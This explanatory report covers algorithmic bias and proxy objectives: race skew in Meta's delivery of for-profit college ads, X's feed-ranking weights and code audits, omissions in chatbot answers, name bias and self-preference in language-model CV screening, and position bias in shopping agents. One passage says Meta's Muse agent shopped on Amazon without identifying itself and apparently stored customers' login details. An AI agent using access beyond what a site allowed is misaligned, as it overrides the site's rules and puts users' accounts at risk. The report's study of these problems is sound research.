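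The ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024. In all six comparisons, Black users made up a larger share of the people who saw the for-profit college's ad. The gaps ranged from 2 to 7 percentage points, and five were statistically significant, even after correction for multiple tests. The exception was the pair of colleges whose student bodies differed least. Unlike the 2021 audit, this one counted people reached instead of impressions, so repeated showings could not inflate the result.

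When the researchers used pictures from the colleges' own ads, the gaps grew to between 9 and 13 points, and all six were significant. The for-profit colleges' ads showed a Black person and the public colleges' ads showed a white person, as did most of the colleges' own ads with faces. These larger gaps reflect both the colleges' choice of picture and Meta's response to it, so the neutral ads better test what Meta's software does by itself.

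A third set of ads was for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, for-profit universities that had faced lawsuits or fines over deceptive marketing. Black users made up a larger share of the audience for all three ads than for the public college ads run alongside them, and two of the gaps were significant. In one comparison, Black users were 52% of the for-profit ad's audience and 44% of the public college ad's audience.

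Interest is harder to separate from bias here than it was for drivers. Black users might know Strayer better, or have relatives who went there. The researchers tried to limit this effect by avoiding elite colleges and targeting random voters who lived away from the colleges, but they acknowledge they couldn't eliminate it. But if for-profit colleges spent years advertising to Black communities, some of that familiarity comes from the marketing. A system that learns from past clicks could continue the pattern after a college stopped targeting those communities.

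### When race is only a guess

Only a handful of US states record race in their voter files. Elsewhere, auditors can estimate it from a person's surname and where they live. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, tested this technique on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew. They assigned a voter a race when its estimated probability exceeded 50%. Of the voters labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black.

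Errors this large mostly hide skew rather than produce false accusations. Suppose a platform shows a job ad to 8% of Black users and 12% of white users, and a comparison ad to 10% of each group. An auditor with accurate labels and groups of equal size finds that Black users are 40% of the job ad's audience and 50% of the comparison ad's, a gap of 10 points.

Now suppose half of the 1,000 people labelled Black are white, and 15% of the 1,000 labelled white are Black. The job ad reaches:

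Labelled Black: 500 × 0.08 + 500 × 0.12 = 100

Labelled white: 150 × 0.08 + 850 × 0.12 = 114

People labelled Black are now 100 of 214 viewers, or 47%, and the gap has shrunk to about 3 percentage points. If the platform had shown the job ad to 10% of everyone, the wrong labels would have made no difference, because each group would still have seen it at the same rate.

If auditors know how often the labels are wrong, they can correct for the errors. In this example, 100 people labelled Black and 114 people labelled white saw the ad, which gives auditors two equations they can solve for the two unknown rates, 8% and 12%. Imana and colleagues propose a correction of this kind. In simulations with a target audience of 10,000, it detected skews that the ordinary test missed, including cases where skew made Black users 8% to 26% less likely to see the ad and white users correspondingly more likely.

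The researchers have not yet tried the correction on real ads. It treats the error rates as exactly known, so its results may look more certain than they are. Both the correction and the finding that errors only hide skew assume that the platform's software responds to people's actual race. That assumption could fail if the software responds to neighbourhood, because the auditor also uses neighbourhood to guess race.

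### How far the findings reach

A paired-ad audit can't show why Facebook's software showed one employer's ad more to men and another's more to women. The software might have learned from who clicked on earlier ads, who already followed the company, or something else that correlates with sex. Dotto reports that, in the Dutch case, Meta acknowledged its algorithm can use gender data, but that doesn't show how much the data affected any particular result.

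These audits also cannot show how common skew is. The researchers chose employers and colleges where they expected to find it, a sensible way to test whether a platform can produce it at all. The 2021 audit covered three kinds of work and cost nearly $5,000. Estimating the average skew across all job ads would take a representative sample, and outsiders would have to pay to run each ad.

The 2021 Facebook figures are also out of date for US job ads. Meta introduced its correction for US housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit ads later that year. The correction did not cover the college ads, and Global Witness was still complaining in 2025 that Meta had not made the same changes outside the US.

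Evidence from other platforms is more limited. Journalismfund Europe's *Automated discrimination* describes job ads that journalists bought in five European countries. It reports that the split between men and women was also visible on Google, but possibly smaller. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) studied Google Search ads that a US state agency ran in 2024 for a website with advice and grants for people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally.

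The agency ran two campaigns with the same settings except for their goal. When it asked Google to maximise clicks on the ad, men received 55% of impressions among users whose sex Google had inferred. When it asked for further clicks within the website, men received just under 49%, with no consistent skew from week to week. The difference suggests that the goal mattered, and men clicked on the ad more often in the first campaign.

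Corpus and Koenecke say they can't isolate the cause, and they had no second ad for comparison. Search ads appear when people type particular words, so more men than women may have been searching for business terms. When the researchers later ran separate campaigns for men and women, women also cost more to reach. The percentages exclude users whose sex Google had not inferred.

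## How a feed scores posts by proxy

The designers of a social media feed may want people to come away better informed, or glad they looked, but software can't measure either outcome directly. It can record whether someone liked a post, replied to it or watched a video to the end. Feeds therefore predict these actions, known as engagement, and rank posts by the predictions. Engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what its designers want.

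Platforms sometimes ask users directly about the posts they see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys about single posts and buttons such as "Show less". Many platforms have trained models to predict the survey answers and use those predictions in ranking. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so engagement still decides most of the order.

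### A reply worth 27 likes

A post's score is mainly a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of different actions, so it depends heavily on the weights.

In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes it as a standard engagement prediction system, like those most big platforms use. A companion release included a file with the weights. Bekavac and Mayer report that one reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author engaged with it.

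This example compares two posts and considers only likes and replies. The model predicts that a user will like post A with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.01. For post B, the probabilities are 0.02 for a like and 0.03 for a reply.

Post A: 1 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37

Post B: 1 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.83

Post B ranks higher, even though it would get fewer likes and fewer reactions in total. If 1,000 similar people saw each post, A would get about 100 likes and 10 replies, and B about 20 likes and 30 replies. B's score would be the same whether it was a good question that people enjoy answering or an insult that makes them furious.

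With these probabilities, B wins whenever a reply weighs more than four times as much as a like.

A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that the company values replies highly, since a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score much. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded among X users, with likes and reposts making up the rest. If the model's predictions matched those proportions, a weight of 27 would make replies contribute about twice as much to the average score as likes.

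### Whether engagement measures the right thing

In test and survey design, construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A history exam has poor construct validity if pupils with neat handwriting get better marks for the same answers.

Whether engagement is a valid measure depends on what it is supposed to measure. It works fairly well if a company wants people to stay on the site. Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. The extra time is useful to a company that sells advertising, but it doesn't show that anyone was better informed or glad to have stayed.

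Brown gives one reason the two can differ, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between desires and second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Someone who wishes they spent less time on their phone may still scroll for an hour every night, and the system records that hour as interest. Brown argues that behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires, so a feed that learns from behaviour will tend to frustrate them.

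A proxy can do a lot of harm that nobody intends, as a case from American health care shows. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted the patients with the greatest medical need, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients got lower risk scores. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

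The software predicted costs well, so predicting them more accurately would not have fixed the problem. Similarly, a feed can become better at predicting replies without becoming better at finding posts that people are glad to have read.

### What users said they wanted to see

Milli's team tested the gap between engagement and preference on Twitter in February 2023, a few weeks before the company published its code. They recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first 10 tweets the ranked feed would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the 10 newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

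Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For every tweet they said what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also judged its leaning, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about each side.

Milli and colleagues report the differences between the feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings varied within the chronological feed. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. The ranked feed's political tweets were also 0.24 SD more partisan and 0.24 SD more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling 0.17 SD worse about their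 opponents.

Overall, users wanted to see the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, and the ranked tweets made them a little happier as well as angrier. But users wanted to see the political tweets chosen by the ranked feed less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users wanted in general and a misleading one for politics.

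The ranked feed was angrier than the feed of accounts people had chosen to follow, so their choice of accounts alone doesn't explain the anger. People also said they wanted the political tweets selected by the ranked feed less.

The study has clear limits. Its participants came from an online work platform and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also measured reactions to single tweets at one moment. Milli and colleagues point to an experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023) on Facebook and Instagram, which found that ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility toward political opponents over periods of up to three months. That experiment couldn't test whether ranking changes what people choose to write, which might matter more in the long run.

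### Ranking by something else

The researchers also tested a different objective on the tweets they had collected. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent, and −1 if they didn't. The 10 highest-scoring tweets, out of about 20, made up a new feed, which was less angry, less partisan, and less hostile than the engagement feed.

But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed built on what people say they want might therefore show them fewer posts by people they disagree with. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that did not attack opponents, hostility fell a good deal without that side effect.

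Stated preference is also a proxy. It may be closer to whether people are glad they looked, but a person can sincerely want to see posts that misinform them, and survey answers may reflect what people think they ought to want. The researchers also had an easier task than a platform would, because they ranked each tweet by the user's actual answer. A platform would have to predict the answer for millions of tweets the user had never rated.

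The effect on whom people hear from may depend on which groups are studied. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking by engagement increased what people saw from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference reduced it. A proxy can evidently skew a feed by race even when the company is only trying to predict clicks.

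Companies worry that they would lose users if they ranked posts for other objectives. The evidence so far is limited but mildly encouraging. Some platforms have found that using survey answers in ranking improves retention, and Piccardi and colleagues found that moving hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much those people liked and shared. Bluesky makes experiments easier by letting outsiders build feeds. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a Bluesky feed whose users can inspect and change the ranking.

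### Replying to posts people disagree with

Epstein and colleagues looked more closely at which kinds of engagement are poor proxies. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 US users of X, chosen to match the population by ethnicity, sex and party. Participants rated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model trained on human judgements then rated how strongly each post in their feeds expressed those values.

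The accounts people followed tended to share their values. The average correlation was 0.30, where 1 would mean that values ranked in the same order for a person as in the posts from those accounts. The correlation between people's values and the values the ranked feed amplified was −0.15. The ranking gave more prominence to posts about conformity, security and tradition, and less to posts about caring and dependability.

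Most of the mismatch was among Democrats, with a correlation of −0.23. For Republicans the correlation was −0.04, and in a second study it was slightly positive. These correlations are small, and sharing a value differs from wanting to read about it. For example, someone who cares little about tradition might still be curious about what traditionalists think.

People tended to like and repost posts that expressed values they held, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 in both parties. For replies, the correlation was close to zero (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). People seem to like posts they agree with and reply to posts they want to argue with.

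If so, a heavy weight on replies would lead the feed to show people more arguments. They would reply to some of these, and the next round of training would count those replies as further evidence of interest. Epstein and colleagues offer this loop as an explanation but acknowledge they haven't tested it. Their evidence about replies is slight. They recorded 961 actions by 149 people, and 6.8% of those actions would be only about 65 replies. X's live weights in 2024 weren't public, so the ratio of 27 may no longer have applied.

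Engagement can also reflect little more than what the system showed people earlier. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of 1,000 users for 30 days. Each simulated user picked a post at random from a feed of 12 and reacted to it or commented on it, so popularity couldn't measure quality. When the feed ranked posts by popularity across the whole network, the early reactions a post got by chance predicted its later exposure almost perfectly.

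When the simulated feed instead recommended posts that users with similar histories had liked, early luck made no difference. Real feeds mix many signals and their users read the posts, so the effect is unlikely to be as clear on X. But when a popular post gets more popular, a company can't conclude from this alone that the post deserved it.

### One reply's route through X's code

Bekavac and Mayer examined the code that X released in September 2025, which runs to about 615,000 lines. Because of its length, they started from the finished feed and traced each component back to whatever produced it. They then sorted the components into four levels by how much an outsider can check.

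| Level | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The 48-hour age limit on posts |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, without the live numbers | The penalty for posts by people the viewer doesn't follow |
| Interface only | A request to another system, and the kind of answer it returns | Labels from Grok, X's own language model |
| Opaque | Little more than a name | A table of "evergreen" posts picked for extra distribution |

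The example used to illustrate the system is a reply by a user with a paid checkmark. X's software may show the reply to someone who doesn't follow that user.

The software first has to find the reply. About 35 sources supply posts by people the viewer doesn't follow. Settings outside the published code determine which sources run and how many posts each provides. The software then applies rules that an outsider can check completely, discarding duplicates, posts over 48 hours old, and posts the viewer has already seen.

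Next, the software attaches information to the reply, including whether its author has a checkmark and how closely the reply matches the viewer's interests. If X has turned on the Grok component, the software also attaches Grok's labels. All of this information comes from systems that are not in the release.

A model called Navi then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the software adds up the predictions using the weights. Two penalties follow. The software multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply:

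0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

The reply keeps just over 56% of its score. It would need a starting score about 1.8 times as high to rank level with an original post from someone the viewer follows. This is a demotion, meaning the post remains available but fewer people will see it. If post B from the earlier example were such a reply, its score would fall from 0.83 to about 0.47, still above post A's 0.37.

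After scoring, four optional filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The remaining posts go into the feed, along with ads, suggested accounts and about twenty other kinds of item.

The two figures of 0.75 are defaults in the code. X can override them while the system is running, and can use different values for different groups of users in an experiment. X can do the same with the Grok filters, which are off by default, so an outsider can't tell from the default whether they are off on the live site. Bekavac and Mayer therefore describe what the published code would do, which may not be what X does.

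### What the release left out

The audit found 13 places where code still in use depends on something X did not publish. The missing pieces include the ranking models, Grok's instructions for labelling posts, the process that selects "evergreen" posts, and an entire video system that the main feed draws on.

The release lists 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of 0.0. These defaults would give every post a score of zero, so X must set the real values elsewhere. Twenty-two of the weights can be anything from −10,000 to 10,000, so the code doesn't show whether predicting the corresponding actions raises or lowers a post's score. The weight for reporting a post can't go above zero, so a predicted report can't raise the score.

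Grok's labels raise the problem of construct validity again. The code can attach 13 annotations to a post, including "spam", "low quality" and a score for "slop", a slang term for worthless, mass-produced content. The release defines none of them. Nobody can judge whether the "low quality" label measures what it is meant to without knowing what X means by it. Language models also carry social and political biases, so an undefined label could hold back some speakers or viewpoints, and an auditor could not check for this from the code.

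A label's reassuring name doesn't show what the label covers. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Files exported from a Muse system in September 2026 contained a list of blocked websites, called a "safety blocklist", that included the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Another of Grok's labels describes a post's political leaning, such as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in X's code, the label is only for statistics and doesn't affect recommendations. The audit found nothing in the release to contradict this. However, the system can record how many posts of each leaning it has shown a particular user, and anything that might use those records is missing from the release.

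An auditor who had Grok's instructions might still be unable to reproduce a decision. The system labels a post once and stores the result, and the model could return a different label if run on the same post again.

### Paying for reach

The blue checkmark used to mean that Twitter had confirmed an account was authentic and notable. Now people buy it through a subscription. In the code from March 2023, the software by default multiplied a paying author's scores by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for viewers who didn't. Suppose a viewer follows the authors of both posts in the earlier example, and only A's author has paid. A's score rises from 0.37 to 1.48, well above B's.

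Those multipliers are gone from the 2025 release. The checkmark is now one of the facts supplied to the Navi model, which may have learned to predict more engagement for subscribers, or less, or much the same. Without the model, nobody outside X can tell. An older component that puts subscribers' posts first is also still in the code, and X's push notification system still calls it. (The European Commission's December 2025 fine against X covered the checkmark's design but not its role in ranking.)

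Replacing the multiplier with a model input makes the link between subscribing and reach much harder to check. Readers of the 2023 code could see exactly how much reach a subscription was meant to buy. If the newer model gives subscribers a similar advantage, it does so through learned values that X did not release, and there may be no single number that anyone at the company chose.

Old code can also mislead auditors. The 2025 release still contains parts of the 2023 system that the main feed no longer uses, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who searched the files for suspicious names could easily report these as current practice. Bekavac and Mayer avoided this by checking that each component was connected to the feed X now serves.

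### The weights X published in 2026

In January 2026, X published a rewritten version of the system, though heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that it remained unclear how the software judged content. X released working weights on 13 August, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"; Antipov, 2026). X's Keith Coleman told TechCrunch, as quoted by Slashdot, that outsiders could now run the ranker themselves. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine either release.

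The most detailed account of the new weights is *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI. It describes about 60 predictions for each post, with weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post.

The weights of -234 for a report and 0.5 for a like are multiplied by the predicted probabilities that this particular viewer will report or like the post. A 0.1% chance of a report takes 0.234 off the score, and a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05. Reports that other people have already made don't enter the formula directly, though they might affect the model's predictions or X's moderation. Some readers mistakenly applied the weights to counts of reports and likes, so they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

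With the new weights, post A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10 and post B scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.16. B still ranks higher, even though a reply is now worth 10 likes instead of 27. But if A is an original post and its author and the viewer follow each other, X raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20. A then scores 0.25 and ranks above B.

The new code can also lift one post that wasn't lucky early on to around fifteenth place in a feed, if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 impressions. But posts from people the viewer doesn't follow must pass 26 additional checks before they can appear, so a post can be visible to its author's followers and hidden from everyone else. The author couldn't find out whether other people see the post by asking a few followers.

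Publishing the weights fills one of the largest gaps that Bekavac and Mayer identified in the earlier code, although outsiders still can't confirm that the published version is the one running on X. Publication also doesn't show whether the weights reward the right things. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, whether someone does it to recommend the post to a friend or to make fun of it.

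## What language models include and leave out

A chatbot such as ChatGPT gives one answer, whereas readers of X's feed can keep scrolling through a list of posts, even though a language model may label them. Someone who asks a chatbot for an accountant in Leeds might get the names of three firms and no indication of which others it left out.

Suppose 40 firms would suit a user. A page of search results links to ten of them, and the next page links to ten more. A chatbot names three. The firm in fourth place loses far more than it would on a search page, even if it is almost as good a match as the third.

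The three names can also change from one request to the next. Chatbots run on large language models, software that learns from a vast amount of text and writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The choice usually involves some chance, so identical requests can return different outputs, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, a study of hiring. If a firm appears in 30% of answers, an owner who checks once has a 70% chance of not seeing it, and an owner who checks five times has a 17% chance (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). An owner who asks once and doesn't find the firm can't tell whether the chatbot nearly always leaves it out or just did so this time.

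### How a source drops out of an answer

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the model writes the search query. A question such as "Should I get a heat pump for my old house?" might become "heat pump savings older homes", which would find articles about money and miss one about noise. The search returns a limited number of pages, and the software can't open all of them. The model works from passages in the opened pages, and its answer draws on only some of those passages. A useful article could be left out at any of these points.

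The links in a chatbot's answer are an incomplete record of the pages it visited. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a review of AI search audits, describes work by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the pages a chatbot apparently visited from those it cited. It also cites Grossman and colleagues, who found little overlap among the sources in Google Search, the AI Overviews Google adds to some searches, and its chatbot Gemini. A site that ranks well in Google's search results may therefore be missing from Google's AI answers.

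Publishers cause some of the omissions. A website can post a file called robots.txt that asks automated visitors to stay away. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that, among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites asked at least one AI agent to stay off the entire site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A chatbot could therefore have a worse choice of news than a person with a browser.

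Some of these blocks only target software that collects training data, so a chatbot could still fetch a page to answer a question. But many publishers block both kinds of software. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reports that of almost 100 top news sites in the UK and US, 79% blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked bots that fetch pages for live searches.

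AI companies may also avoid certain publishers. CJR's *How AI browsers sneak past blockers and paywalls* found that Atlas, OpenAI's browser, seemed to avoid reading content from media companies that were suing OpenAI. When asked to summarise an article in PCMag, whose owner had sued OpenAI, Atlas pieced together a summary from tweets about the article, syndicated versions and other outlets' coverage. CJR did not see this pattern in Comet, another AI browser.

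The "safety blocklist" in Meta's Muse agent would also work at this stage, but the evidence for it is thin because Bekavac and Mayer relied on one set of files that somebody had posted online. The list also doesn't show why Meta included the *New York Times* and the BBC. Both block every AI bot that Press Gazette's report covered, so Meta may have been avoiding publishers that had told AI companies to stay out.

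### Which news outlets get cited

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) reports the largest count of what AI search systems cite. It covers more than 366,000 citations in 65,000 responses from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models, collected from a website where people compare two systems' answers side by side. About 9% of the citations, or some 33,000, were to news sources.

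A small number of outlets received a large share of the citations, and the cited outlets leaned clearly liberal. The models rarely cited low-credibility sources, so the blocking by reputable publishers had not filled these answers with misinformation. Citation counts alone can't show whether the liberal lean arose because the models passed over conservative outlets or because they found fewer relevant, accessible articles from them.

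Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news significantly affected which answers users preferred. A company that tuned its system to user satisfaction would therefore get little signal that the system cited a narrow or lopsided set of outlets.

Citations are also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) told chatbots to cite any sources they consulted. They cited sources least often for Hindi, at 86%, compared with about 94% for Turkish and for the US and Canada. But how often a chatbot cited sources was unrelated to its accuracy.

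### Job applicants with the same CV

Employers increasingly have software read CVs before a person does, and a US class action against Workday, which sells screening software, has brought the practice to court. Researchers usually test for bias much as they would in a paired-ad audit, by giving a model two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the results.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They made four pairs of fictitious applicants for each of about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

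Only the pairs with a split decision affect the result. With GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's model from 2023, the white-named applicant alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black-named applicant alone in 443:

Gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Human employers provide a rough comparison. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names, slightly smaller than GPT-3.5-turbo's.

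None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Four showed no significant gap and nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points. Most later models also favoured women. These are the results for five of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
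| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, treated the groups almost identically. This is good evidence that a model can screen CVs more evenly than employers do, at least on this test, but not that every recent model will. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, nearly twice the size of the employers' gap, which ran the other way. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points.

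Gao and colleagues think changes in how companies train models explain the reversal, but they didn't test this, and their only model from before 2024 was GPT-3.5-turbo.

Other work supports parts of the result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 kinds of job and found little or no bias from names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste.

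The result may not hold in a more realistic setting, though. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) that added realistic context to the task. Simple instructions to avoid bias then stopped working, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

### When the question is pay

Keita and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to predict what salary a person would earn based on their CV. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. They gave each model every version twice, once with instructions to act as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior hiring expert.

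The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

But the men's CVs also had adjectives such as "decisive", and the women's had ones such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. A model might estimate higher pay for anyone described as decisive, man or woman. The researchers then gave 300 CVs the same wording in both versions. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

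A model could therefore put more women on a shortlist and also suggest paying them less. An employer who tested only the shortlist would conclude that the software favoured women. The two studies mostly used different models, so they don't show that any one model does both.

The wording of a job posting can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download and found that assertive wording lowered female candidates' scores, while warmer, more cooperative wording partly reversed this. Most of the effect came from stating the candidate's sex or race outright.

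Comparing men's scores with women's can also miss an effect that names have on both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with nameless copies. One Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score with a name than without one, whether the name was male or female. A Claude model gave a well-qualified applicant a higher score when the CV had a name of either gender. An employer who hid only some applicants' names would have treated applicants unequally.

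### The order of the pile

The way an employer sets up the comparison may matter more than applicants' names, which get most of the attention. Roy and colleagues tried six ways of asking a model to judge CVs. When it had to choose between two CVs, their order significantly affected its choice. Numerical scores generally distinguished better-qualified applicants from worse ones more reliably than a pass or fail.

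An applicant could lose an interview because of the order in which the software presented the CVs to the model. An employer can guard against this by running each comparison in both orders and counting it as a tie if the preferred CV changes, though this doubles the number of comparisons.

Language models can also favour CVs they wrote themselves. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They had seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write new versions and then judge the CVs. Most models strongly favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

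The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If an applicant with a self-written CV had a 10% chance of making the shortlist, an equally qualified applicant who used the employer's model would have a 12.3% to 16% chance.

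GPT-4o did not consistently favour CVs it had written over those from other models, so if an employer used it, the people most disadvantaged would have been those who hadn't used AI at all. Telling the judging model to ignore where a CV came from, or having several models vote, reduced the preference for AI-written CVs by 17% to 63%. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. An ordinary discrimination check wouldn't find this bias, because it has nothing to do with race or sex.

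### Shopping by agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task, such as buying headphones. When an agent looks through a shop's list for the user, its tendencies in choosing products determine what the user buys.

Language models tend to pick the option listed first. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, compared with the 50% expected if order had no effect. The figure rose to about 65% when little else set the products apart, for example when a seller's cue was worth less than a 3% difference in price. When the prices were the same and there was no other cue, every model chose the first product at close to the maximum rate.

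This bias is easy to overlook when results are pooled across listing orders. Suppose an agent always picks the first of two pairs of headphones. If a tester lists pair A first in 50 trials and pair B first in another 50, the agent buys each pair 50 times, which looks fair. In a shop that always lists A first, the agent would buy A every time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* warns that an even split in pooled results doesn't show that an agent is indifferent between products.

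Instructions don't fully correct an agent's bias toward products in certain positions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents in a mock shop and told them not to let a product's position influence them. The instruction affected models differently and did not remove the bias. Adding that the user cared about price reduced the effect of position but did not eliminate it.

People also favour the top of a list, as the Bluesky study of academic papers found. But someone who shops through an agent may see only the purchase, and none of the other options they would have seen if they had shopped for themselves.

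The bias toward buying the first item also gives power to whoever orders the list. If a shop sells the first position to an advertiser, an agent with this bias will often buy the advertised product, and the user may think the agent picked the best one.

### Advertising in answers and shops that shut agents out

There is far less evidence on advertising inside chatbots than on ad delivery at Meta. The debate so far is mostly about labels. In *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, Pachal (2026) calls labels on sponsored sources a fair idea but thinks the harder question is whether the agent is loyal to the user.

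A label also doesn't show users which hotel would have been in the answer if another hadn't paid to be there. Finding that out would mean asking the same question many times with and without advertising, since the answers vary anyway, and only the company can easily do this.

A whole shop can also disappear from an agent's choices. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from shopping on its site (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). According to a passage quoted in *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant* (Gruber, 2026), Amazon complained that Meta had not told it about the access, and that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details.

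Gruber thinks it is normal for a company to cut off unauthorised software, but points out that Amazon couldn't stop a human assistant from shopping for an employer. Amazon and the agent's maker both stand to gain from controlling what customers see. A shop keeps that control by blocking agents, and loses some of it to an agent's maker if the agent gets in.

People who tried to use Muse on Amazon saw a message that it was unauthorised, so they knew Amazon was excluded. Someone who asks an agent to find a good pushchair, without naming a shop, might not learn which shops it couldn't access.

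### Whether models notice what is missing

Companies already use language models to judge other models' work, and such a judge might be able to catch what a chatbot's answer leaves out. However, these models have been much worse at detecting omissions than mistakes.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can detect what is missing from a text. Models of the time did poorly, and they did worse when less was missing. Some models that reason at length before answering often produced reasoning three times as long as the document. Models did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap.

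Language models probably have trouble noticing deleted text because of attention, the mechanism they use to find the parts of a text that matter for the next word. Attention matches against words that are present, so a deleted sentence leaves nothing to match unless a placeholder marks the gap. In real use, nobody can insert that placeholder without already knowing what is missing.

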